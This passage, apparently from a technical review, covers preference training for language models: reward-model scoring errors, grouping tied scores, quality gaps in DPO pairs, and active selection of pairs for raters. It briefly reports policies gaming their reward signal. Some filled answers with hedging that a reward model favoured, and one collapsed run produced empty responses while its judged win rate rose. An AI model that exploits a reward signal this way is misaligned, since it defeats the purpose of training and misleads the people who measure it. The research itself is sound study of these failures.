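The effect of a scoring error also depends on the stage of training. The factor exp(score/β) describes the policy that training would eventually reach. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied how a policy changes on the way there under policy gradient, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. Each response influences an update in proportion to its current probability. They proved for a simplified policy that wrong scores on sufficiently improbable responses have almost no effect over a limited period of training.

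A policy that still fails often therefore learns mostly from the contrast between failures and ordinary successes. Misjudging an excellent response does little harm at that stage, because the policy almost never produces one. Errors among good responses start to matter once those responses become common. Meta's view fits an early policy that fails often, and the theorem becomes more relevant as the policy improves.

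Shang and colleagues also tested a version of accuracy that ignores a mistake if the rejected response scores below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models and four small policies, this version usually predicted the improvement from training better than ordinary accuracy did, which supports the idea that errors on low-scoring responses matter less. But its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4. Giving more weight to probable responses did not consistently improve the predictions, so the evidence that probability matters is mainly theoretical.

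Even when every response is scored accurately, a policy can get stuck just below its best responses. In one simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, a second had 0.8 and all others had −1. If the policy started out much more likely to produce the second response, it settled on that one and took a long time to find the best. When the researchers wrongly scored the second response at −1, the policy learned the best response without first settling on the second. Slow progress from good to excellent responses therefore doesn't always mean that the reward model fails to distinguish them.

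### Different scores for equally good responses

A reward model can also make the opposite error and prefer one of two equally good responses. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this oversensitivity and measures it by specificity, the chance that two equally good responses get the same score, within a small tolerance. It uses a separate measure for ordinary mistakes, discriminative ability, which is the chance that the better of two unequal responses gets the higher score.

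For example, the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" has several correct answers because the tournament includes singles and doubles. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scored −18.8. With a tolerance of 3 points, the model's discriminative ability on this prompt was 83.3% and its specificity was 25%.

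An accurate reward model can still be oversensitive. Suppose quality comes in distinct levels, and the reward model's error is always less than half the distance between levels. The model then never ranks a better response below a worse one, but it almost never gives two equally good responses identical scores. If the errors are uniform and the tolerance is a tenth of the distance between levels, discriminative ability on neighbouring levels is 99.5%, but specificity is only 19%.

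The extra score would do no harm if it only led the policy to name Djokovic every time, but it could if it followed a feature that the policy can exaggerate, such as cautious wording. To test this, Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of responses. In 80% of the pairs, one response was right and the other wrong. In the other 20%, both were equally correct, but the preferred one contained more words like "possibly". Policies trained on the reward model's scores first improved at the task, then filled their answers with hedging and got worse.

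Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, can make small differences more harmful. It generates several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03 therefore have the same effect as scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8. If a strong policy's responses are nearly equal in quality, GRPO can turn noise into a full-sized training signal. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses when the rewards came from a Bradley-Terry reward model.

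Viswanathan and colleagues instead replace the scores with a few levels. They run the reward model four times on each response, randomly switching off 2% of its units each time, and use the variation to estimate how uncertain the score is. They put responses in the same group if every pair in it is likely to differ in score by less than a set amount. The group with the lowest average score gets the lowest reward, the next group gets a reward one point higher, and so on. In the hedging experiment, this reduced hedging and preserved task performance.

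The method loses some real distinctions. On a benchmark of prompts with several correct answers, specificity for one reward model, GRM, rose from 41% to 79%, but discriminative ability fell from 97% to 83%. The share of prompts on which every correct answer outscored every wrong one dropped from 83% to 35%. Both the losses and the gains in specificity were much smaller for the two Skywork models.

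The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four reward models and two drift penalties, and tested it on three benchmarks. Grouped scores did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the researchers counted no significant losses. Some of the benefit came from limiting the damage done by training. The starting model solved 47.2% of problems on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. After training against GRM with the weaker drift penalty, it solved 39.5% with the original scores and 45.9% with grouped ones. Each setting had only three runs, so the lack of significant losses is only limited reassurance. In one setting, a single collapsed run with grouped scores lowered the average on MATH from 51.6% to 33.4%, but the runs varied too much for the drop to count as significant.

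Rubric refinement improved policies by breaking ties, and grouping improved them by creating ties. Both can help because a doctor can check the difference that the urgent-imaging criterion identifies, whereas the question gives no reason to score Djokovic above Farah. But grouping relies on the reward model's uncertainty, so it can also treat an excellent response and a merely great one as tied. Developers who use grouping should have careful raters compare a sample of the tied pairs, especially those with the highest scores, to check whether the responses are equally good.

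## How large the quality gap in a training pair should be

Under DPO, the update depends on how the two responses differ, so even a correctly labeled pair barely changes the policy, or changes it in unhelpful ways, if the responses are nearly identical. Experiments suggest that a moderate quality gap avoids most of this problem. Widening the gap further usually helps less than improving the preferred response.

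### The DPO update

Written out, DPO's score for a response is β × log(its probability under the policy / its probability under the starting model), with β again the strength of the drift penalty. Differentiating the usual loss on the score margin shows that each training step changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

β × w × (g₁ − g₂), where w = 1 / (1 + exp(margin))

Here g₁ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the preferred response's log-probability fastest, and g₂ is the same for the rejected response. The weight w falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.27 at 1 and 0.05 at 3, so a pair has less influence once the policy has learned its order.

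At the start of training, the policy is identical to the starting model, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) points out that this holds however far apart the two responses' ratings are. A pair rated 6 and 0 starts with the same weight as a pair rated 6 and 5. If the model learns more from the first pair, the reason must be that the difference between g₁ and g₂ is more useful or the label is more reliable.

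### Nearly identical responses

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats g₁ and g₂ as lists of the responses' features. Suppose the task is to write code that finds the largest number in a list, and the preferred response is max(xs). If the rejected response is min(xs), the difference between the two includes the choice of the maximum over the minimum. If the rejected response is max(0, max(xs)), which fails only when all the numbers are negative, both responses take the maximum, so that feature cancels out and the policy learns only to avoid the unnecessary zero.

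A small difference can also make the preferred response less likely. Suppose g₁ is (1, 0) and g₂ is (1.2, 0.1), so the step is along (−0.2, −0.1). Taking the dot product of each gradient with this step gives a change in log-probability of −0.2 for the preferred response and −0.25 for the rejected one. The margin grows and the loss falls, but both responses become less probable, and their lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. With a very different rejected response, say g₂ = (0, 1), the changes would be +1 and −1. Researchers call the joint fall likelihood displacement, and Pang and colleagues cite it as a common reason for discarding close pairs.

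Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show what this means for a whole dataset. In the case described earlier, where preferred and rejected responses come from separate sources, the best DPO policy multiplies each response's starting probability by

(probability among preferred responses / probability among rejected responses)^(1/β)

and rescales. If the two sources are the same, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the policy doesn't change.

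Cai and colleagues' experiments show that wrong labels are only part of the problem. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on programming problems. Every preferred response was a GPT-4o solution that passed the tests, and every rejected response failed at least one. Rejected responses from smaller models worked better than failures from the model being trained in all 18 combinations tested. For the 14-billion-parameter model, replacing failures from its original version with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model raised the success rate from 59.7% to 63.3%. The researchers suggest that a model's own failures are often nearly correct, so they contrast little with the preferred responses.

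They also compared rejected responses from a single model that passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. Training on the responses to which the policy had assigned lower probability gave a success rate of 63.1%, against 61.9% for the more probable ones. Pairs with the same measured quality gap can therefore differ in how useful they are for training. A very large gap does not guarantee a useful pair either. At three of the four policy sizes, using gibberish of matching length as the rejected response added little beyond fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone.

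### Wrong labels

Swapping the label on a pair reverses the sign of g₁ − g₂. The weight starts at 0.5 either way, so a wrong label initially produces a step of the same size as a correct one, in the opposite direction. If a share q of the labels on similar pairs is correct, the average first step is 2q − 1 times as large as with perfect labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this factor is 76% at a quality gap of 2 and 24% at a gap of 0.5.

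Wrong labels then gain weight as training goes on. Once the policy favours the better response by a margin of 2, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.12 and a mislabelled one has a weight of 0.88. If 88% of labels are correct, the effects of correct and wrong labels cancel out at this margin, and the policy stops widening it. A minority of wrong labels therefore limits how strongly the policy favours the better response, but doesn't make it favour the worse one.

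Experiments with reversed labels give mixed results. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. This raised its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 64.3, while training with every label reversed lowered it to 63.2. But in *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a model's mathematics score rose slightly even when it was trained to prefer solutions with wrong answers to solutions with right ones. All four combinations of right and wrong answers in the preferred and rejected solutions raised the score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Either the final answer is a poor guide to which solution has better reasoning, or some of the gain comes from DPO training regardless of the labels.

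### How wide is wide enough

Pang and colleagues found that ordinary DPO worked better with wider gaps. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two responses' ratings and trained LLaMA-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each group. Performance fell as the gap narrowed on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's responses with those of a reference model. The close pairs probably also had more wrong labels.

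He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *AIR* that the gap can be too wide. They collected responses from 17 open models, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score them from 0 to 9, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on sets of 30,000 pairs. Training on pairs scored 2 or 3 points apart gave an average benchmark result 1.29 points higher than training on pairs 1 point apart, and 5.42 points higher than training on pairs at least 4 points apart. The researchers suggest that very wide pairs make the task too easy and encourage overfitting. The widest pairs may also have had worse preferred responses, since the researchers describe balancing the number of pairs between groups but not their absolute scores.

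Geng and colleagues paired responses from seven Qwen 2.5 models in all 21 combinations, always labelling the larger model's response as preferred, and used GPT-4o to measure average quality on a scale from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off rather than declining.

These thresholds don't give developers a universal minimum. A gap of 2 on He and colleagues' scale describes a single pair, while 0.55 is an average over a dataset in which some rejected responses were better than the preferred ones. The judges and scales also differ.

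Choosing pairs with a large quality gap can still reduce the amount of training data needed. Lee and colleagues had an AI judge rate the reasoning in 16,500 pairs of mathematics solutions. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps gave accuracy on hard problems within 0.65 points of the 60% achieved with the full dataset. Widening the gap by taking preferred solutions from stronger models improved performance in science and programming but did little for mathematics, the subject of the training data.

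### Better responses at the same gap

He and colleagues also compared pairs with good and poor preferred responses while keeping the distribution of gaps the same. Training on pairs in which the preferred response scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points higher overall than training on pairs in which it scored 6 or less, and 17.1 points higher on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. Since the gaps were the same, the rejected responses were better too, so pairs of good responses were more useful than pairs of poor ones with similar gaps.

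Pan and colleagues separated the two factors more directly, starting from the same Tülu model. Improving the preferred responses while keeping the gap nearly constant raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 7.1 points in one comparison and 8.7 in another. Widening the gap while keeping the preferred responses identical raised the win rate by only 0.8 and 1.4 points. The changes in quality and in the gap were broadly similar in size, between 1.6 and 3.2 points on the reward model's scale, so the difference in results isn't simply due to quality changing more than the gap.

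The ratio in Pan and colleagues' formula partly explains why the rejected response matters less. Making bad responses even worse changes the ratio mainly for responses that are already rare among the preferred ones, which the policy is unlikely to learn to produce in either case.

### Learning from two weak responses

Geng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, because their best training data came from weak models. Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one raised its average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, with responses from much stronger models and ratings from GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0. The larger Qwen model scored only 57.5.

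A simpler experiment shows how a policy can go beyond both responses in a pair. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Fine-tuning it to imitate responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, but training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised it to 81.1. When both responses had three headings, DPO hardly changed the average. DPO can push a policy far past the preferred response in whatever way that response differs from the rejected one, which is useful when the difference is correctness but gives absurd results when it is the number of headings.

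Geng and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple classifier that learns from two others. Each classifier is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on how closely it aligns with the correct direction. Training moves the learner towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. If their alignments are a₁ and a₂ and the learner's is a, the useful part of the update is proportional to

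(a₁ − a₂) × (1 − a²)

This is positive whenever the preferred teacher is better, even if both teachers are worse than the learner. The teachers' errors also affect the update, but in a high-dimensional space they rarely line up with the learner's errors. The formula suggests a limit for strong policies, since the second factor falls from 0.75 at an alignment of 0.5 to about 0.10 at 0.95.

Labeling the pairs in these experiments took little effort, because the researchers assumed that the larger model's response was better. GPT-4o's labels matched this assumption on 80.5% of the pairs, and using them instead gave a similar average score of 62.9. The assumption doesn't always work. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that preferring a 7-billion-parameter search model to its 3-billion-parameter counterpart lowered a stronger model's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a question-answering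 benchmark. The paper suggests that the two models had learned different skills during training, so they differed in more than quality.

In Geng and colleagues' experiments, improving the preferred responses helped the policy until those responses came from a model about as strong as the policy itself. Beyond that point, the gains soon levelled off. This may explain much of the apparent conflict with Pan and colleagues, whose comparison used responses from UltraFeedback, a dataset built with 2023 models. Many of those responses were probably worse than the policy's own, so improving them would still have helped. Training with Pan and colleagues' weakest preferred responses also raised the policy's win rate, from 12.7% to 21.3%, as the delta learning hypothesis predicts.

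DPO made the policy worse than before training in two of the 21 Qwen pairings. In both, the preferred responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The probabilities of preferred and rejected responses both fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy was learning to avoid good behaviour, because even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

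### Using close pairs without the comparison

Pang and colleagues recovered some value from close pairs with a training method called MixDPO. It first applies DPO to the pairs with larger gaps, from widest to narrowest. It then fine-tunes the policy to imitate the preferred response in each remaining pair and ignores the rejected one. The imitation loss directly raises the preferred response's probability, which avoids likelihood displacement. A wrong label also does less harm, because the policy then imitates a response almost as good as the better one.

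For LLaMA-3-8B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.4% with ordinary DPO and 14.4% with MixDPO, but the win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. MixDPO's AlpacaEval 2 result also depended on how many pairs counted as close. It was 14.4% with 7,387 close pairs but only 3.8% with about 30,000, roughly the same as before preference training.

MixDPO's gain comes from good example answers, so it doesn't show that the comparisons in close pairs were informative. To test whether it matters that the examples came from close pairs, researchers could fine-tune on equally good preferred responses from wide pairs. For tied pairs, developers can instead use the tie-based methods described earlier.

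### What a margin filter discards

Tsai and colleagues measured how quickly the supply of training pairs shrinks as the minimum gap in ratings increases. In three rounds of training, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts, and GPT-4o rated those responses and one of its own from 0 to 6.

| Minimum gap | Selected pairs | Average rating of rejected responses | Length-adjusted win rate |
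|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

Raising the minimum quality gap from 1 to 5 discarded 99% of the pairs, yet the win rate never changed by more than 2.4 points. Each setting had only one run, so even the best result, at a minimum gap of 3, could be due to chance. The experiments date from 2024, and GPT-4o served as both rater and final judge.

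The flat win rate could mean that each wide-gap pair was much more informative than a narrower one, or that most of the data was redundant. Either way, a strict filter saves little on labelling, because the developer must generate and rate all the responses before discarding most of them. The remaining pairs also compared excellent responses with terrible ones, so they don't train a model to tell good responses apart.

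A fixed minimum gap excludes more pairs as a policy grows more consistent. If the ratings of its responses to a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of random pairs differ by at least 2 points. If the standard deviation falls to 0.5, only 0.5% do. When Tsai and colleagues trained a Mistral model with a minimum gap of 2, the number of new pairs fell from 63,978 in the first round to 27,261 in the third. Each round used different prompts, so the model's improvement may not explain the whole drop.

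Strict filters may also remove useful prompts. He et al. got better results from prompts on which five models' responses had similar scores than from prompts on which the scores varied widely. The advantage was 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard.

Some developers filter pairs by both quality and gap. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses per prompt and pairing the best with the worst. For helpfulness data, the developers kept a pair only if the best response scored above 6 and outscored the worst by at least 2. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the policy from just learning a length preference.

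### Several things change with the gap

Most of these experiments changed more than the quality gap, which is why their results conflict less than they seem to.

| Experiment | Kept the same | Changed or may have changed with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, three subsets | Number of pairs | Label errors, absolute quality |
| He and colleagues, groups by gap | Number of pairs | Label errors, absolute quality |
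| Geng and colleagues, 21 pairings | Prompts, starting policy | Label errors, quality of both responses |
| Tsai and colleagues, minimum gap | Prompts, approximate rating of preferred responses | Label errors, number of pairs, share of preferred responses from GPT-4o |
| Pan and colleagues, identical preferred responses | Preferred responses | Label errors, quality of rejected responses |

For example, widening the gap from 1 to 3 may remove many wrong labels, while widening it from 3 to 5 removes few and mostly makes the rejected responses worse. Performance would then rise and level off even if the gap had no effect of its own. Pan and colleagues came closest to isolating the gap, and they found the smallest effect.

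The best β also depends on the data. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces earlier results in which raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 43% to 33% on pairs with small gaps but raised it from 7% to 31% on pairs with large ones. An experiment at β = 0.1 would strongly favour close pairs, while one at 0.5 would show almost no difference. Researchers comparing gap sizes therefore need to tune β separately for each size, as well as match the number of pairs, the preferred responses and the share of correct labels.

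## Choosing which pairs to send to raters

Developers can generate far more pairs than raters can judge. Eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts make 28,000 pairs. Active selection means choosing pairs for raters so that each label provides as much information as possible.

Pairs whose outcome the reward model can't predict are natural candidates, but not all of them are informative. The model may predict 50% because it hasn't yet learned what raters prefer, in which case a rater's answer will teach it something. It may also predict 50% because the responses are about equally good, in which case the answer will be close to random. Several selection rules separate these cases well in theory, but in experiments with language models they have not consistently outperformed random selection.

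### Information gain

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, studied robots that learn what a user wants by showing two movements and asking which is better. The robot keeps a set of hypotheses about the user's preferences, and each hypothesis predicts the user's answer. The robot then asks about the pair with the largest information gain:

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

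H is the uncertainty in bits, as before. The first term is the learner's total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the user's preferences, which is the rater's own expected uncertainty.

| Predicted chance that the rater picks A | Total uncertainty | Rater's expected uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% under every hypothesis | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
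| 95% under half, 5% under the other half | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 60% under half, 40% under the other half | 1 bit | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 95% under every hypothesis | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 |

The average prediction is 50% in the first three rows, so a rule that uses only the average can't tell them apart. If every hypothesis predicts 50%, the rater's choice leaves all of them as likely as before, but if half predict 95% and half predict 5%, a single choice nearly settles which half is right. A detailed response and a brief one make such a pair if raters strongly prefer one length but the learner doesn't know which.

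In the paper's example, a user's ideal speed for the robot could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking the user to compare 4.9 with 5.1 divides this range in half, as does asking about 2.5 and 7.5, but the user can barely tell 4.9 from 5.1. If each metre per second away from the ideal lowers quality by 1 and the user follows the Bradley-Terry model, the close pair provides about 0.007 bits and the distant pair about 0.74.

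An older rule, volume removal, ranks pairs by how much probability the answer is expected to remove from the hypotheses. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the user the same movement twice gets the best possible score under this rule. The rule had worked in practice only because search algorithms usually returned some other pair.

Fifteen people tested the two rules in two simulations, a car and a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 people tested them on a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The study with people did not include random questions, but with simulated users, information gain produced slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did.

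The same calculation gives a stopping rule. If the developer can express the cost of a question in bits, the learner should stop when no remaining pair's information gain exceeds its cost. The cost can differ between pairs, which is useful for text because judging two long proofs takes much more time than judging two short replies.

This approach depends on a realistic model of when raters are unsure. If the learner predicts a confident answer about two programs but the rater can't see the security flaw in one of them, the calculated gain will be far too high.

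### D-optimal selection

Listing hypotheses is difficult for a reward model with many weights. D-optimal selection uses Fisher information instead, which for several weights takes the form of a matrix:

M = sum over pairs of p(1 − p) × d dᵀ

Here p is the predicted chance that the rater picks the first response, and d is the list of differences between the two responses' features. The larger the determinant of M, the smaller the region of weights that fit the labels. D-optimal selection chooses the pairs that increase the determinant most.

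Suppose a reward model has only two features, length and number of examples. Earlier labels gave 10 units of information about the weight on length and 1 unit about the weight on examples, so the determinant is 10 × 1 = 10. The table shows the effect of adding one more pair.

| Difference in length | Difference in examples | p | New determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 10.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 12.50 |
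| 0 | 1 | 95% | 10.48 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 50% | 10.03 |

The best pair differs in the feature the model knows least about and has an uncertain outcome.

*Reviving The Classics* applies this to reward models in repeated rounds:

1. Train the reward model on the labels collected so far.
2. Generate candidate pairs and take the activations just before the reward model's final layer as each response's features.
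3. Use the current model to estimate p for each pair.
4. Choose a batch of pairs that gives a large determinant, have them labelled, and start again.

Checking every possible batch would take too long, so the researchers start with all the candidates in the matrix and calculate, for each pair, how quickly the determinant would fall if that pair counted slightly less. They keep the pairs with the largest effect. One version also includes the information from earlier labels, as in the example above, to avoid collecting the same information twice.

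The experiments compared eight selection rules on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using responses from three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The two D-optimal versions generally ordered responses best for a given number of labels, and their results varied least between runs. They also worked better with small batches and frequent retraining. Existing reward models supplied all the labels, so the experiments don't show how the rules perform when people find some pairs much harder to judge than others.

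### Pairs whose order is still uncertain

D-optimal selection reduces uncertainty about the weights, even when the order of the responses is already clear. Zhao and Jun argue that this wastes labels if the aim is to order every pair correctly. Their simpler method gives each pair a score for its remaining uncertainty:

remaining uncertainty = half the width of the confidence interval − |estimated gap|

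The score is positive while the interval includes zero. At each step, the method chooses the pair with the highest score.

The rules can choose different pairs. Suppose the learner estimates one pair's gap at 0.1, with an interval from −0.2 to 0.4, and another's at 2, with an interval from 0.2 to 3.8. The remaining uncertainty is 0.2 for the first pair and −0.2 for the second, so Zhao and Jun's method chooses the first. But if we treat the gaps as unrelated and the intervals as 95% ranges for normal distributions, a label provides roughly 0.004 bits of information about the size of the first gap and 0.06 about the second. Information gain and D-optimal selection both choose the second pair.

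Zhao and Jun proved how much their method can reduce the number of labels needed when the pairs share no features and one gap is much smaller than the rest. Suppose one pair has a gap of 0.1 and 99 have a gap of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their method needs about 200 labels, while a rule that uses only the interval's width needs 10,000 because it keeps labelling all 100 pairs until it has settled the hardest one.

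The proof assumes that no pair is exactly tied and that labels follow the preference model however small the gap is. Whether to send near-ties to raters depends on the second assumption. If raters still lean towards the better response, enough labels will reveal the order. If the gap is too small for raters to detect, more labels won't reveal it, and the method will spend the rest of the budget on random labels once it has ordered the other pairs.

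Bıyık and colleagues instead penalize pairs that they expect the rater to be unsure about. They also use a logistic formula, so for raters who follow it exactly, the two approaches differ only in their goal. Ordering every pair requires labels on near-ties, but learning as much as possible from each label usually doesn't. When training a policy, determining which of two responses is better is rarely worth the labels it takes if the gap between them is only 0.1.

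Zhao and Jun tested their method on Anthropic's comparisons, using the original human labels. Reward models trained on the pairs this method selected predicted held-out preferences more accurately, averaged over 50 runs, than models trained on pairs selected by five other rules. D-optimal selection did well early on but then improved slowly, while choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps started slowly and caught up later. The test provides limited evidence about real near-ties, because the public data may lack the comparisons with the weakest preferences, which Bai and colleagues discarded when they trained their own models.

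The smallest-gap rule failed in a synthetic test with 60 easy pairs and 40 near-ties. All the near-ties had nearly the same mix of features, so the learner got little information from their labels about the features that mattered for the easy pairs. A developer shouldn't collect labels only on near-ties, even when raters can judge them.

### Small margins in the policy's own scores

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested small-margin selection in DPO training. The researchers first trained LLaMA-3-8B on 10,000 preference pairs. They then used this policy to generate eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, and calculated the DPO score margin for all 28 pairs per prompt. For each prompt they labelled one pair, which was either the pair with the smallest margin, the pair with the largest margin or a random pair.

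Training on the pairs with the smallest margins gave the best policy, followed by random pairs and then the pairs with the largest margins. The same order held when selecting among prompts with randomly generated pairs. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the 15,000 others made the policy worse.

In the experiments described in the last section, pairs with very close quality ratings were poor training data. Here the margin comes from the policy being trained, before anyone has labelled the pair. A correct answer and a wrong one can have a margin near zero if the policy hasn't learned to tell them apart, and that pair is well worth labelling. The policy's margins were also a weak guide to the labels, since the policy agreed with the labeller on 54% to 55% of the pairs with small margins and on only 61% to 63% of those with large ones.

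In a longer, three-round experiment, the policy kept improving with small-margin selection, but with random selection it stalled and then got worse. Yang and colleagues also tried spending more of the budget early or late. With GPT-4 as the judge, the final policy beat the reference responses 13.5% of the time when the budget shrank each round, 13.1% when it stayed constant and 12.1% when it grew. Spending more early may help because a better early policy produces better responses for later rounds, but the differences are small.

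Yang and colleagues used a reward model, PairRM, as the labeller, and it can pick a winner however similar the responses are. They counted every label as equally expensive, though they acknowledge that people would find some pairs harder than others. Their result therefore shows that small-margin pairs are worth labelling when the labeller can tell the responses apart, but it doesn't show that human raters could tell them apart.

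### Selecting by effect on the policy

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) selects pairs according to how they would change the policy. For each pair, it calculates the difference between the gradients of the two responses' DPO scores. It then repeatedly chooses the pair whose difference is largest in directions that earlier selections haven't covered. This resembles D-optimal selection with the policy's gradients as features, but it omits the factor p(1 − p), so it doesn't avoid pairs with a predictable winner.

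A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so the researchers make the calculation practical by using a small set of added parameters and compressing each gradient to 8,192 numbers. They also scale every gradient to the same magnitude, because the method would otherwise favour short responses, which tend to have larger gradients.

ActiveDPO was tested on summarization and long-form question answering with three policies of 2 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, the method chose 50 of 3,000 pairs. The resulting policies generally earned higher rewards than those trained with random selection or two other active methods. One of those methods, which favours large margins, did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. For each task, the same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the final policies, so some of the gain could come from fitting that model's errors.

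Lin and colleagues expect selection methods to perform more similarly when labels are noisy or models are larger. Close pairs from a strong policy are likely to have noisy labels, so a better selection method may have its smallest advantage on these pairs, which are the ones developers most need help with.

Another experiment suggests that selected pairs don't transfer well between models. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two different datasets and then trained both versions on the same three sets of preferences. One preference set gave the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other. Pairs selected for the current policy may be a poor choice for a later one.

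### Comparison with random selection

Lee and colleagues (2026) report much less encouraging results in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. Their active method first chooses the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then picks the pairs with the largest DPO margins. They tested it on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with four policies of up to 7 billion parameters. The judges ranged from a small, older reward model (DeBERTa) to GPT-5. The same judge labelled the training pairs and measured how often the new policy beat its starting version.

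Active selection had a higher average win rate than random selection in 10 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, and a lower one in the other 17.

| Task | Judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Beaver, a safety reward model | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Helpfulness | Skywork V2, a strong reward model | Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3% | 64.3% |
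| Helpfulness | Skywork V2 | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% |
| General instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |

Random selection won all six comparisons with a GPT-5 model as the judge, by 3 to 19 points. Each combination had only three runs, and some averages depend heavily on a single run. With Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, random selection lowered accuracy on standard benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9, which suggests that one run collapsed. In one such collapse, the policy ended up producing only empty responses while its win rate rose above 70%.

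There is only weak evidence for Oh and colleagues' suggestion that active selection may stabilize fragile models. Active selection avoided the collapse in that setting. On general instructions with DeBERTa as the judge, however, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points of benchmark accuracy with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection.

Oh and colleagues explain the overall result by saying that modern models learn most of what they need in pre-training, and that the models' own responses are varied and relevant enough for them to learn the rest from a random sample. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that the active method chose the wrong pairs. It favours pairs with large margins, which Yang and colleagues found to be worse than random selection. The results are good evidence against favouring large margins, but Oh and colleagues didn't test near-tie selection, information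 gain or D-optimal selection.

Active selection also took 181 seconds per round of selection and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. The extra time is a serious drawback when an AI judge can label more pairs cheaply, but it matters much less when each label takes an expert half an hour.

Developers who use active selection should still have raters judge some random pairs. Accuracy on selected pairs isn't comparable with accuracy on random ones, because a rule that favours near-ties lowers any reward model's measured accuracy. A random sample also shows whether the selection is helping.

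### More samples and harder prompts

Selection can't help much if all the candidate pairs are alike. The simplest remedy is to generate more responses to each prompt. If quality is normally distributed, the average gap between the best and worst response is 1.13 standard deviations with two responses and about 2.85 with eight. If the spread in quality of a policy's responses halves, the best and worst of five are about as far apart on average as two responses were before. If the spread falls to a quarter of its original size, it takes about 50 responses to get the same gap.

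Pairing the best response with the worst requires identifying them first. Raters can rank all the responses, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT, but that takes more of their time. A reward model can rank them without taking up raters' time, but some of the responses it scores highest and lowest are those it scores least accurately. If it scores longer responses higher, the chosen pairs will mostly contrast long answers with short ones. If it can't detect security flaws, it may never select the pairs that would train it to detect them.

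Harder prompts create contrast between responses because the policy sometimes fails on them. If it answers a question correctly with probability q, two responses differ in correctness with probability 2q(1 − q). That is 50% when q is 50%, 18% when q is 90% and 2% when q is 99%. But the answers may also be harder to check, as with Meta's more complex prompts. And the reward model may learn to judge proofs, for example, without getting better at comparing replies to everyday requests.

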